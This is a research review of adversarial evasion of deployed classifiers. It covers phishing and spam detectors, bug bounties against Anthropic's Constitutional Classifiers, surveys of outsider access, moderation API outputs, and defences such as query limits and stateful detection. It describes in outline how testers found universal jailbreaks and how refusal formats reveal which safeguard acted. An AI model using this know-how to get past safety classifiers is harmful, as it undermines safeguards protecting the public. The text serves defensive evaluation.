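The 100 pages cannot be used to calculate a rate of attack. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues report about 9,000 uncertain samples for July 2022 alone, and neither source explains why the two totals differ. Most of the uncertain samples were unlike anything in the training data, and the researchers examined only a small subset of the rest, so dividing 100 by either total would be misleading.

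Skilled attackers are also unlikely to appear among the uncertain cases. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) describe a commercial detector of this kind that blocks pages it confidently judges to be imitations of a known brand and passes pages that look very different from every brand it tracks. Staff inspect only the pages in between. An attacker who had optimised a page against a good surrogate would aim for a confident pass, and staff would not inspect a page that received one.

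If criminals made 50 pages this way in a month and 45 passed with high confidence, the other five would be among the 4,600 uncertain samples. A random selection of 100 of those samples would miss all five about nine times out of ten. The study therefore gives little reason to think that nobody uses sophisticated methods, though it is good evidence that simple ones can cause trouble for a commercial detector.

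Researchers also cannot easily verify whether the strategy they infer was the attacker's real one, according to *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reused the 100 pages. A blurred logo, for example, might be an attempt to fool the detector or a bad copy.

A phishing page that gets past the detector must still deceive its visitor. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised other pages as fake. Counting every page the detector missed would therefore overstate the harm, just as counting unreadable messages would overstate the success of an attack on a spam filter.

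### Expertise, layers and missing feedback

A 2021 contest provides better evidence of what attackers can do without gradients. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, contestants had to change the source code of ten phishing pages so that seven classifiers accepted them but the pages looked the same to a visitor. Each page earned a point for every classifier it fooled, for a maximum of 70. The number of queries decided ties.

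The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, which is fewer than ten for each combination of page and classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field, so an expert with feedback may have little need for a surrogate. The winners were the last to submit their solution, and the third-placed team was the first. A team can save queries by spending more time on each one, so counting queries leaves out an important part of the effort.

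Attackers of deployed systems may get much less feedback. The poster by Apruzzese and colleagues describes Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers aim to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the last layer. The system's response draws on several layers and takes time, so a spammer may not know which layer blocked a post or whether a classifier was involved.

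A surrogate could be useful here because the spammer gets so little feedback from the target, but that also makes a good surrogate hard to build or check. A ready-made text classifier might resemble one layer of the filter, but the spammer could not use it to learn about a limit on how many posts a new account can make. Experiments on single classifiers can therefore overstate how much a surrogate helps against a complete filtering system.

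### Attacks in the wild

Criminals have evaded deployed classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service that US states used to check benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or showed images of someone else to the camera. In a later case, a man used wigs to pass the checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud, according to US prosecutors. None of these methods requires access to a model.

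In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues judged that the research demonstrations they had catalogued in email and malware detection, including the Proofpoint case, "did not result in attacks in the wild". They did not explain how they established this, and a criminal who had successfully used one of the methods would have had no reason to report it.

Evidence since the original phishing study has added little on this point. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) examined more than 451,000 real phishing sites and found that attackers' usual methods included simple visual changes. Attackers also exploited weaknesses in how the detectors processed a page, which suggests that some attackers understood the systems fairly well. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion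 detection, repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

Even a complete collection of successful attacks would not show how attackers found them. A spam message without the word "prize" looks the same whether its author studied a surrogate, tried ten versions on the target or made a lucky guess. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for research on the forensics of adversarial inputs. In their slides, they write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

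A collection of cases cannot show how common such attacks are either. That would require counting all attempts, including those nobody noticed, and a company can record only the attacks it notices. Reports also overrepresent researchers, who publish their successes to gain credit, while criminals keep theirs quiet.

According to Apruzzese and colleagues, attackers prefer simple methods because they have no reason to pay for a sophisticated attack when a cheaper one works. This preference could change if simple methods stop working or if AI systems make the technical work of sophisticated attacks cheaper. A survey of attacks from 2022 is therefore only a rough guide to what attackers will do later.

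### Anthropic's first bounty programme

A developer that organises its own test can record failures as well as successes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has done this with its Constitutional Classifiers, which check users' messages and the model's replies for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and restricted content that Anthropic uses to generate training examples.

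*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports on a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active. Testers had to find a universal attack, a single method that would get detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. They had ten questions to work with and could earn up to $15,000 per report.

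The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 per cent interval about 3,200 to 7,400) and submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report had seemed to succeed, but this was due to a flaw in how Anthropic had connected the classifier to the model.

Anthropic described the system's architecture to these testers, and for most of the programme it told them which answers met the standard before letting them try once more. An ordinary user would have neither advantage and might not know whether an answer was correct. The testers' failure is therefore more reassuring than the same failure by users without this information.

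The payments may have limited how hard the testers tried, however. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 for each estimated hour of work. A better-funded attacker could hire more skilled people or keep them working longer. Sharma and colleagues also note that testers received their reward once an answer was half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger.

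The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict for normal use and would make it harder to attack. An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on a sample of real conversations. Sharma and colleagues tested that version with automated attacks, so the thousands of hours of human testing apply to the stricter prototype.

### Tests of the later systems

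*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further bounty tests of four systems. The first had separate classifiers for messages and replies, like the 2025 prototype, but its thresholds let far more ordinary traffic through. The second judged each reply together with the message that prompted it. The third used a small classifier to select suspicious exchanges for a larger one. The fourth, intended for production, replaced the small classifier with a check on the guarded model's internal calculations.

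Testers now had eight questions. In the table, a finding is high-risk if an attack produced answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. A universal attack had to do this for all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 100,000 attempts | Universal attacks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
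| Message and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The testers estimated that they took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal attacks on the first system. Nobody had found one against the similar but stricter prototype in thousands of hours of testing. The thresholds may explain much of the difference, but the later testers also had fewer questions to answer.

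Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and made one high-risk finding, which took 30 hours. This version refused only 0.05 per cent of production traffic, so the result does not depend on blocking many ordinary users. Testers averaged nearly two attempts per minute, which suggests that they automated some of the work. Few ordinary users could send so many suspicious messages without risking their accounts.

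The production version has the lowest rate of findings, but one finding is too few to show that it is the most robust. If it were as vulnerable as the first system, testers would make 3.7 high-risk findings on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would make one or none about 12 per cent of the time if attempts were independent. Attempts are not independent, because one skilled tester can make several findings, so the uncertainty is probably larger. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and payments between some of the tests.

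A bounty can miss universal attacks that exist. Testers in the bounty on the two-stage system made 569,000 attempts without finding one, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal attacks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The footnote does not give the experts' hours or level of access, so it is unclear whether they succeeded through skill, better tools or extra information.

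### Official testers and the effect of access

Cunningham and colleagues thank two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the research organisation FAR.AI for testing various versions of these guardrails. They do not report what access each tester had, how long it spent testing or what it found. Anthropic's first bounty therefore remains the best-documented case of testers having more information than the public. Those testers received a description of the system and feedback on their answers, which is much less than white-box access.

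These details affect what a result means for outsiders. If an institute had a guardrail's parameters, its failure to break the guardrail is more reassuring and its success is less alarming. Readers therefore need to know more than whether official testers "broke" or "could not break" a guardrail.

The production version could be harder to imitate because its first check depends on calculations inside a closed language model, which an outsider with a separate text classifier cannot reproduce. Cunningham and colleagues found that this kind of check agreed less with separate classifiers than two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Inputs developed on a separate classifier might therefore work less well against the production version, but the researchers did not test this.

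The bounties also do not show whether a surrogate helped. Sharma and colleagues mention that some participants used other language models to develop their attacks, but they do not compare those participants' results with everyone else's. Such a comparison could mislead, because more skilled testers might have been more likely to use other models.

A developer could avoid this problem by giving a surrogate to a randomly chosen half of the testers, but high-risk findings are too rare to be a practical measure. Even if a surrogate doubled the rate of findings, the test would need about 25 findings in one group and 50 in the other to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. At the production version's rate, that would take about five million attempts per group, compared with fewer than 1.7 million across all four of Anthropic's later tests. A more practical trial could use a weaker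 filter or count how many individual questions each group got answered.

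## Surveys and product documents on what real systems expose

In experiments, researchers choose how many queries the attacker gets and what the target returns. To judge whether those choices are realistic, we need to know what deployed systems expose. The main evidence is a survey of people who build AI systems and the documents developers write for their customers.

### A survey of 271 practitioners

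Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what third parties could access in their systems. Of these, 201 answered every question, and about half of the 271 had models in production. The researchers recruited from April to July 2023 through Twitter, LinkedIn, personal contacts and online groups for AI professionals, and did not pay participants. They excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. They presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024.

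The survey covered AI systems of every kind, not just text classifiers. Participants stated whether third parties could access their project's training data, its parameters, and the finished model's inputs and outputs. Those with several projects had to pick one, "for example your favorite".

| Part of the system | Open to third parties | Not accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
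| Parameters | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Inputs | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

The rows add up to less than 100 per cent, partly because some respondents skipped questions. Of the 203 who answered all four, 89 let third parties submit inputs and see outputs but kept the parameters and training data private. Another 68 gave no access to anything. These two groups make up 77 per cent of the complete answers, so Grosse and colleagues conclude that outsiders can generally either submit inputs and see outputs or do neither.

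Some of the exceptions matter for surrogates. About 20 participants let third parties submit inputs but did not show them the outputs. An attacker on such a system would have the most to gain from a surrogate. In roughly 10 per cent of the systems, third parties could see outputs but not choose the inputs. Content moderation can work this way. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) uses real posts collected from a social network, together with the moderation service's decisions on them. An attacker could train a surrogate on such decisions without querying the system.

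In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 4.1 per cent of participants, or about 11 people, reported a system that met the conditions for a white-box attack, which are access to the parameters and the ability to submit inputs. The figure for black-box attacks was 34.6 per cent. This second figure may be too low for commercial services, because the researchers grouped clients with employees, not with third parties. A filter that only paying customers can query may therefore count as closed, even if anyone can become a customer.

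Neither participants who knew more about security nor those at larger companies gave outsiders significantly less access. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access may depend on the business model, the application or the industry. For example, a translation service has to accept text from strangers, while a model that forecasts a factory's energy use doesn't.

### Query budgets in research and in practice

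The questionnaire also asked how many outputs a third party could request in total while the model was available. Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with 11 black-box attacks from an earlier overview, using the smallest number of queries reported for each.

| Queries | Participants whose systems allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
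| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few systems set their limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes larger query budgets than real systems allow. But 24.1 per cent of participants reported a budget above 1,000 queries, and an attack that needs 1,000 also fits within a larger budget. The mismatch is therefore smaller than a row-by-row comparison suggests.

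Grosse and colleagues stress that attacks with small query budgets still matter. They calculate that an attack needing fewer than 100 queries could target 28.8 to 44.4 per cent of the systems. The lower figure includes only systems that allow at least 100 queries, and the higher one adds those that allow fewer. Such an attack could target an additional 5 to 20 per cent of the sample compared with one that needs 1,000 queries. They also warn that a system without a query limit may not stay that way, because its owner can easily add one.

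The comparison is also indirect, because researchers usually count queries per altered input, while the survey question was about a total. Suppose a system accepts 99 queries from each outsider, and an attack without a surrogate uses 20 per text. The attacker then has enough queries for four texts. Training a surrogate on 50 of the target's answers, as Wang and colleagues did, would use about half the queries before the first attempt. Using a published model as a ready-made surrogate avoids those training queries, so such a model is more valuable to an attacker when the total limit is small.

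The first row of the table may also be misleading, because the lowest option in the published questionnaire is "<10", with no separate option for zero queries. Some of the 36.5 per cent may therefore allow a few queries, which would be enough for the attacks that Wang, Liu and their colleagues found to succeed with one to ten attempts per text.

### How far to trust the answers

Grosse and colleagues give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which assumes a random sample. Their participants chose to respond to an advertisement or a message. They all read English, and more than three quarters worked for companies based in Europe or North America. People who volunteer for a survey about their AI project may also differ from those who don't, and the margin does not account for such differences.

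Participants described their own systems, and the instructions allowed educated guesses for the question about query budgets. They could report only the channels they knew about. An owner may not realize that an email header can reveal a model's output, as in the Proofpoint case, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that real exposure may be higher. The choice of a favourite project could bias the results in either direction, since a participant might prefer a new prototype that nobody outside the company can reach or a popular product with thousands of users.

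About 36 per cent of participants were still evaluating uses, developing models or getting them into production. Outsiders can't query a model that nobody has deployed, so these projects could make AI systems look more closed than they are. The survey found no significant correlation between a project's maturity and the access it gave, but its test was strict and could have missed a weak correlation.

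The survey's largest gap is guardrails, the separate classifiers that check what goes into and comes out of a language model. Few companies had them in mid-2023, and the survey excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Many people who now build products on other companies' models and rely on guardrails might not have qualified.

Later surveys do not fill this gap. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on existing models, but the interviews covered how they evaluate those products, not what outsiders can access. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) had only 12 participants. A larger survey, *The Anatomy of Healthcare AI Security and Privacy Research* (2024), collected the opinions of 106 US healthcare professionals on how feasible it was for attackers to gain various capabilities,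 but did not measure access.

*FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing the risks to an AI system, asks whether users get full access, a score, a decision or no feedback, and how easily an outsider could identify the training data. Asking a few hundred owners of text filters those two questions would show much more clearly than the 2023 survey what their systems expose.

### What moderation services return

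Grosse and colleagues planned to ask whether systems hide their confidence scores, but dropped the question after pretests because it did not suit every kind of AI. Product documents give this information for some moderation services, which are classifiers that other companies can use to check their users' content.

The outputs range from yes/no answers to detailed scores. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a free service that returns an overall flag, plus a yes/no answer and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm. Microsoft's *Harm categories* describes a severity level from 0 to 7 for text, which customers can reduce to four steps. Microsoft's older service gave only a yes/no answer for each type of content, according to the company's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*. Some products also let customers control the threshold. According to Google Cloud's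 *Model Armor overview*, customers choose how confident the filter must be before it flags something.

More detailed outputs lower the minimum number of queries in Głuch and Urbanke's theorem. In the earlier example, the minimum would fall from 10 queries with yes/no answers to 5 with four severity levels and 4 with eight. Merging eight levels into four would therefore protect a filter very little in this example, because it would add only one query to the minimum.

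Developers have good reasons to return categories and scores. OpenAI suggests using them to keep logs, route requests and decide what human reviewers should see. The operators of a children's game and a crime-fiction forum might want to block violent text at very different scores, which a single verdict would not allow.

These outputs go to the company that runs the game or forum. A person posting there may learn only that a post has disappeared, so an attacker on the forum could have only decision-based access to a classifier that gives its customers scores. But if anyone can open an account with the moderation service, an attacker who knows which service the forum uses could get scores from it directly.

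OpenAI says in its guide that it plans to continuously upgrade the model behind its service, and warns that rules based on particular scores may need adjusting. An upgrade could also make an attacker's earlier measurements less accurate. The guide does not state how much scores usually change, so it is unclear how long such measurements stay useful.

Guardrails on language models can return words as well as numbers. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier declines a request, the response includes a verdict and usually a policy area and a short explanation, but no score. The policy area narrows down why the request was declined. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that refusals by a classifier, rejections of invalid input and refusals by the language model itself arrive in different formats. Developers need this information to handle each case properly,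 but it also lets an outsider tell which kind of safeguard stopped a request, which the spammers facing Facebook's four layers often could not do.

Anthropic charges for some declined requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It does so only in categories where it measures few false positives, so customers rarely pay for requests declined by mistake. The charge is the same as for any other request, so a failed attempt in those categories costs as much as a successful one.

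### Why developers publish safety classifiers

Some developers go further and publish a classifier's parameters, or weights. In October 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two language models designed to classify content for safety. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and is not given the policy behind the labels, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. The new models take a written policy as input along with each text. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and revise it without retraining the model.

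OpenAI says it made the weights public so that other organisations could run and modify the models, apply their own policies, and read the models' reasoning to see how they reached a decision. It also wanted feedback from researchers and safety specialists. The announcement says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than the new models, which can also be slow and expensive to run. It does not discuss whether attackers could use the models as surrogates.

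OpenAI's partner in the release was ROOST, a nonprofit that supports open safety tools. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* presents it as an advantage that nobody can withdraw the models from platforms that depend on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the same property as a risk of open-weight models in general, since developers cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. For a safety classifier, this means that a small platform can build on it without losing access later, but if someone finds a weakness, the developer cannot fix the copies that other people are running.

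Another reason to release a classifier is to let outsiders scrutinize it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites releasing a safety classifier with its weights, a technical report and benchmarks as an example of good practice, because documentation helps outside researchers study a system. The debate over whether secrecy protects a classifier better than scrutiny is much older than these releases.

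One way to assess a release, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is to estimate its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models already make possible. For a safety classifier, the baseline should include the surrogates that attackers can already download. The first published classifier for a particular kind of harm could help attackers considerably, while the tenth might add very little unless it resembled an important target much more closely than the other nine.

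### When "closed" is a matter of degree

A company can keep its classifier's parameters secret and still have much of what shaped them in common with other companies' models, because many companies start from someone else's model. In the 2023 survey, 48.1 per cent of participants said they fine-tuned third-party models, or trained them further on their own data. The question did not distinguish public models from ones bought under contract, so the share that built on public models is unknown.

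A surrogate can be more effective if it shares the target's base model, partly because a classifier fine-tuned from a public model normally keeps that model's tokenisation. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, tokenisation mattered most for how well attacks transferred. An outsider may not know which base model a company used, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* mentions techniques for inferring it that sometimes work.

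How much the shared base helps an attacker depends on what the private training changed. Suppose a company adapts a public spam filter that gives "claim" a weight of 0.8, "free" 1.2 and "prize" 1.4, and blocks messages that score above 2.3. If training on the company's own data raises "prize" to 2.0, the two filters score "Claim your free prize" differently, but removing "prize" lowers the score to 2.0 on both and gets the message through. If training instead raises "claim" to 2.5 and leaves the other weights unchanged, removing "prize" still gets the message past the public filter, but the private filter scores it 3.7 and blocks it.

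Training data can be partly public too. Among participants who kept their training data inaccessible, 47 per cent took none of it from public sources, but 17 per cent took more than half. An attacker may be able to collect much of the data used by the second group and would then be uncertain only about the private part.

Developers also share methods. OpenAI describes its published classifiers as an open-weight version of an approach it first developed for internal use. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that developers of open and closed models adopt each other's techniques. An outsider who knows the approach can tell roughly how a closed system works, but not which mistakes it makes.

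A classifier that reads a written policy has a fifth component, the policy itself, in addition to the four that Biggio and Roli listed. Someone who has the weights but not the policy cannot reproduce the verdicts, even if the company deployed a public model unchanged. Such an attacker has only grey-box access, despite knowing every parameter. The policy may not be hard to guess, however, because many platforms publish rules for their users, and even a platform that kept its exact policy secret would have to tell users what they may not post. In the study of the social network, language models were given the moderation service's own criteria, and those with public weights detected harmful posts as accurately as proprietary ones.

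## Tests of defences that limit what an attacker can learn

A filter's owner can limit what attackers learn from its answers, and can train the filter so that studying other models helps attackers less. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes system-level defences, such as hiding scores or watching for suspicious queries, from defences trained into the model. It describes system-level defences as inadequate on their own, because attacks that use a surrogate model can succeed without the target's parameters.

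### Hiding scores and limiting queries

A filter that returns only a verdict, without a score, doesn't reveal how close a blocked message came to passing. But Krishna and colleagues copied text classifiers almost as well without scores as with them, although He and colleagues found that attacks based on copies made without scores succeeded less often. Withholding scores also means customers can't use them to sort posts for human review.

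An attacker can also estimate a hidden score from the labels returned for many queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019, *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*) ran an attack of this kind on a classifier of small photographs that returned only labels. The attack always succeeded, but needed an average of 325,200 queries per image. Another label-only attack, which does not estimate scores, needed 14,720.

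Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much limiting queries hinders an attacker who sees scores. Their undefended classifier of small photographs classified 96.3 per cent of ordinary images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 36.6 per cent when the attacker could send 100 queries per image, and to 0.2 per cent with 1,000. A limit of 100 would have helped, but the attacker would still have fooled the classifier on most images.

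The query limits that companies set to manage traffic can be far too high to stop an attack. According to Chen and colleagues, Google's image service allowed each user 1,800 queries per minute in 2019, or 10.8 million in 100 hours. A much lower limit would shut out an online forum that checks every post. An attacker can also open several accounts, and 20 accounts with 50 queries each provide 1,000 answers. Vassilev and colleagues, writing about attempts to copy models, warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around query limits and systems that detect suspicious queries.

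Another option is to make the answers less reliable. Sitawarin and colleagues added random noise to each image before an otherwise undefended model classified it. This raised the model's accuracy after 1,000 attack queries from 0.2 to 66.2 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 96.3 to 89.2 per cent. Text has no close equivalent of faint noise, because randomly dropping or replacing words can change what a message means.

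### Stateful defences

A stateful defence compares each query with earlier ones, looking for patterns across queries that seem unremarkable individually. For example, an attacker might resend a blocked message without "free", then without "prize", then without both.

Chen and colleagues built an early version for images. A separate neural network, the similarity encoder, turns each image into 256 numbers, giving similar images similar numbers. The defence stores these numbers for each account. When a new image arrives, the defence calculates its average distance to the 50 most similar images in the account's history, and flags the account if that average is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary images.

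They then ran several attacks to the end and counted how often the defence flagged them. If the owner bans an account at each detection, the attacker needs roughly as many accounts as there are detections to alter one image successfully. The last column of the table shows the number of queries per detection.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries per success | Detections per success | Queries per detection |
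|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating scores from labels | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Following the decision boundary | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| Estimating scores, with disguised queries | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Surrogate trained on the target's labels | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

The two standard attacks made about 51 queries per account, close to the minimum because the defence needs 50 earlier images for comparison. Disguising the similarity between queries almost tripled the number of queries per account, but the attacker still needed about 97 accounts.

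The attack that used a surrogate triggered the fewest detections. It also failed six times out of seven, even though its goal was easier than that of the other attacks, which had to produce a particular wrong label chosen at random. Chen and colleagues took the low number of detections as a sign that surrogates might make attacks harder to notice, but they did not find a version that defeated the defence.

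A stateful defence cannot detect an attacker's private work on a ready-made surrogate. A good stateful defence also blocks much of what the attacker could have learned by querying, so it makes a published model more useful to them.

Chen and colleagues estimated that storing the defence's query history would cost at most $0.14 a month per user at 2019 prices. If the defence kept the last 10,000 queries, an attacker who wanted to avoid every detection would have paid about $1,500 per image instead of $20. If it kept 100 hours of queries, the attacker would have needed more than a year.

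At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, an honest customer who sends 1,000 ordinary images has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. Banning accounts after a single alarm would therefore drive away many regular customers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a lower rate may be necessary in practice.

Lowering it means catching fewer attacks, as Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved under fairly general assumptions. Suppose a defence flags any two queries whose distance is at most τ, and M is the average distance between two ordinary queries. If the defence measures distance accurately and wrongly flags a share α of ordinary pairs, then

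τ ≤ M / (1 − α).

For example, suppose two ordinary messages differ by 10 words on average. At most half of all pairs can differ by more than 20 words, or the average would exceed 10. A defence that flags pairs that differ by 20 words or fewer would therefore flag at least half of all ordinary pairs. To flag fewer, it needs a lower threshold, but then it misses attack queries that differ from one another by more than the new threshold.

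The formula covers a single pair of messages, but a real defence compares each new message with every message in its history. If two ordinary messages have a one in 100,000 chance of looking suspiciously alike, a new message has almost a 10 per cent chance of matching at least one of 10,000 stored messages, assuming the comparisons are independent. Keeping a longer history helps the defence catch slower attacks but produces more false alarms. Hooda and colleagues also tested two image defences on samples of up to a million pictures. In every setting, catching a larger share of attack queries meant flagging more ordinary images.

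This would be harder with email, because much legitimate mail is repetitive. A shop's receipts may differ only in the name and the amount, and a parents' association may send 200 families the same invitation. A spam filter would have to tell such messages apart from a spammer's variations on one advertisement.

Later designs tried to fix weaknesses in the early defence by Chen and colleagues. *Blacklight* (2020) points out that this defence clears its history after each detection and so catches only a small share of an attack's queries, which leaves it open to a persistent attacker with many accounts. A history shared by all accounts would help, but one customer's messages could then cause false alarms for another. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing queries one pair at a time is unreliable because ordinary queries can be unexpectedly similar. It judges whole sequences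 instead. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) concluded that the designs available at the time did not protect classifiers against black-box attacks.

Stateful defences can also target attempts to copy a model. Hooda and colleagues cite one that forced an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to copy a single model. That would deter someone who wants to send one message, but perhaps not someone who plans to use the copy for thousands.

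*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) reports that judging related queries as a group stopped or sharply reduced standard repeated-query attacks on AI guardrails, but that attackers who adapted to the design could still succeed.

### Frequent updates

An update can make what an attacker has learned out of date. The invented spam filter lets "Claim your free prize" through once the spammer removes "prize", because the remaining words score 2.0 and the threshold is 2.3. If an update raises the weight of "free" from 1.2 to 1.6, the shortened message scores 2.4 and the filter blocks it. But "prize" still adds the most to the score, so what the spammer knows remains useful, and one more change may get the message through.

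An altered text that still fools a classifier after an update has in effect transferred from the old model to the new one. Yuan and colleagues found that altered texts often transfer between networks of the same family, so retraining the same kind of model on similar data might leave many old attacks working. Adding examples of recent attacks to the training data could stop more of them.

There is little direct evidence on how well updates work. Proofpoint cited its five-minute rule changes as protection but published no measurements, and Chen et al. and Sitawarin et al. both attacked classifiers that did not change during the attack. A useful test would measure how many inputs that evaded the classifier still do so after each update, and how many queries an attacker needs to make the rest work again.

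Updates also burden customers, who may have to reset their thresholds, and senders, whose messages may pass one day and fail the next for no reason they can see. Updates also complicate formal verification, which mathematically proves that a model resists certain changes. Vassilev and colleagues say that verification will have to handle rapid changes to AI systems at an acceptable cost.

### Private training data

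Keeping training data private makes it harder to build a surrogate that resembles the target. Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the attacker has neither the defender's training set nor the means to train a model, but they did not test how much protection keeping the data private gives. Such a test would require attacking the same target with several surrogates that differ only in their training data.

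Earlier experiments suggest that keeping the training data private gives limited protection. Attacks in the study by Demontis and colleagues transferred between models that had no training images in common, so an attacker who can collect similar data may be able to attack effectively without the original set. Privacy should help more when the data are unusual, such as one company's fraud records.

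Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a model reveals about any one training example. Vassilev and colleagues note that it does not guarantee protection against copying the model, because it protects the training data and not what the model learned from them.

Keeping training data secret also prevents outsiders from finding faults in it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who found hateful and abusive material in widely used training sets by examining them. If a private set labels one group's ordinary slang as abuse, people whose posts are removed may never learn why.

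### Training on adversarial inputs

In adversarial training, the defender alters inputs to fool the model during training, then adds them to the training data with their correct labels. This is meant to correct errors that an attacker would otherwise find. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the few approaches that have held up against strong attacks, but say that it is expensive and usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. They add that greater robustness can make a system less fair. For a content filter, that could mean wrongly blocking more posts from some groups than from others.

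Chen and colleagues tested a form of adversarial training aimed at surrogate attacks, in which the altered training images come from attacks on several other models. Images made to fool a separate surrogate fooled the classifier 73.8 per cent of the time before this training and 14.4 per cent afterwards. But the classifier's error rate on unaltered images rose from 7.8 to 14.6 per cent, so honest users received almost twice as many wrong answers. The attack no longer added much, because the classifier now made about as many mistakes on unaltered images as on altered ones. Attackers who could query the hardened classifier still succeeded up to 95 per cent of the time, although they set off hundreds of detections.

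### Training against public models

Sitawarin and colleagues ran an early test of almost exactly this threat, in which an attacker studies published models and then attacks a closed one. Their attacker has white-box access to every public model for the task and knows the standard attack methods, but cannot train a model or send a long series of queries to the target. They argue that this attack needs especially few resources and little skill, and that system-level defences do not stop it.

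Their defence, PubDef, creates altered images by attacking a few public models, then trains the new classifier on a mixture of these and ordinary images. The most important choice was which public models to use. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted them into four groups by how they were trained: normally, to withstand blur and similar damage, or to resist one of two kinds of adversarial change. They took one model from each group, or from each of three groups where suitable models were scarce.

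For each of three image collections, the tests combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods, giving 264 attacks on the finished classifier. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images and under the most successful of these attacks. DVERGE and TRS are earlier defences that combine several models.

| Defence | 10 categories: ordinary, attacked | 100 categories: ordinary, attacked | Large photographs: ordinary, attacked |
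|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3%, 0.0% | 81.5%, 0.0% | 80.4%, 0.0% |
| Best adversarial training | 85.3%, 68.8% | 68.8%, 32.8% | 63.0%, 36.2% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6%, 59.6% | 6.3%, 2.1% | Not tested |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9%, 66.7% | 63.9%, 39.1% | Not tested |
| PubDef | 96.1%, 88.6% | 76.2%, 50.8% | 78.6%, 63.0% |

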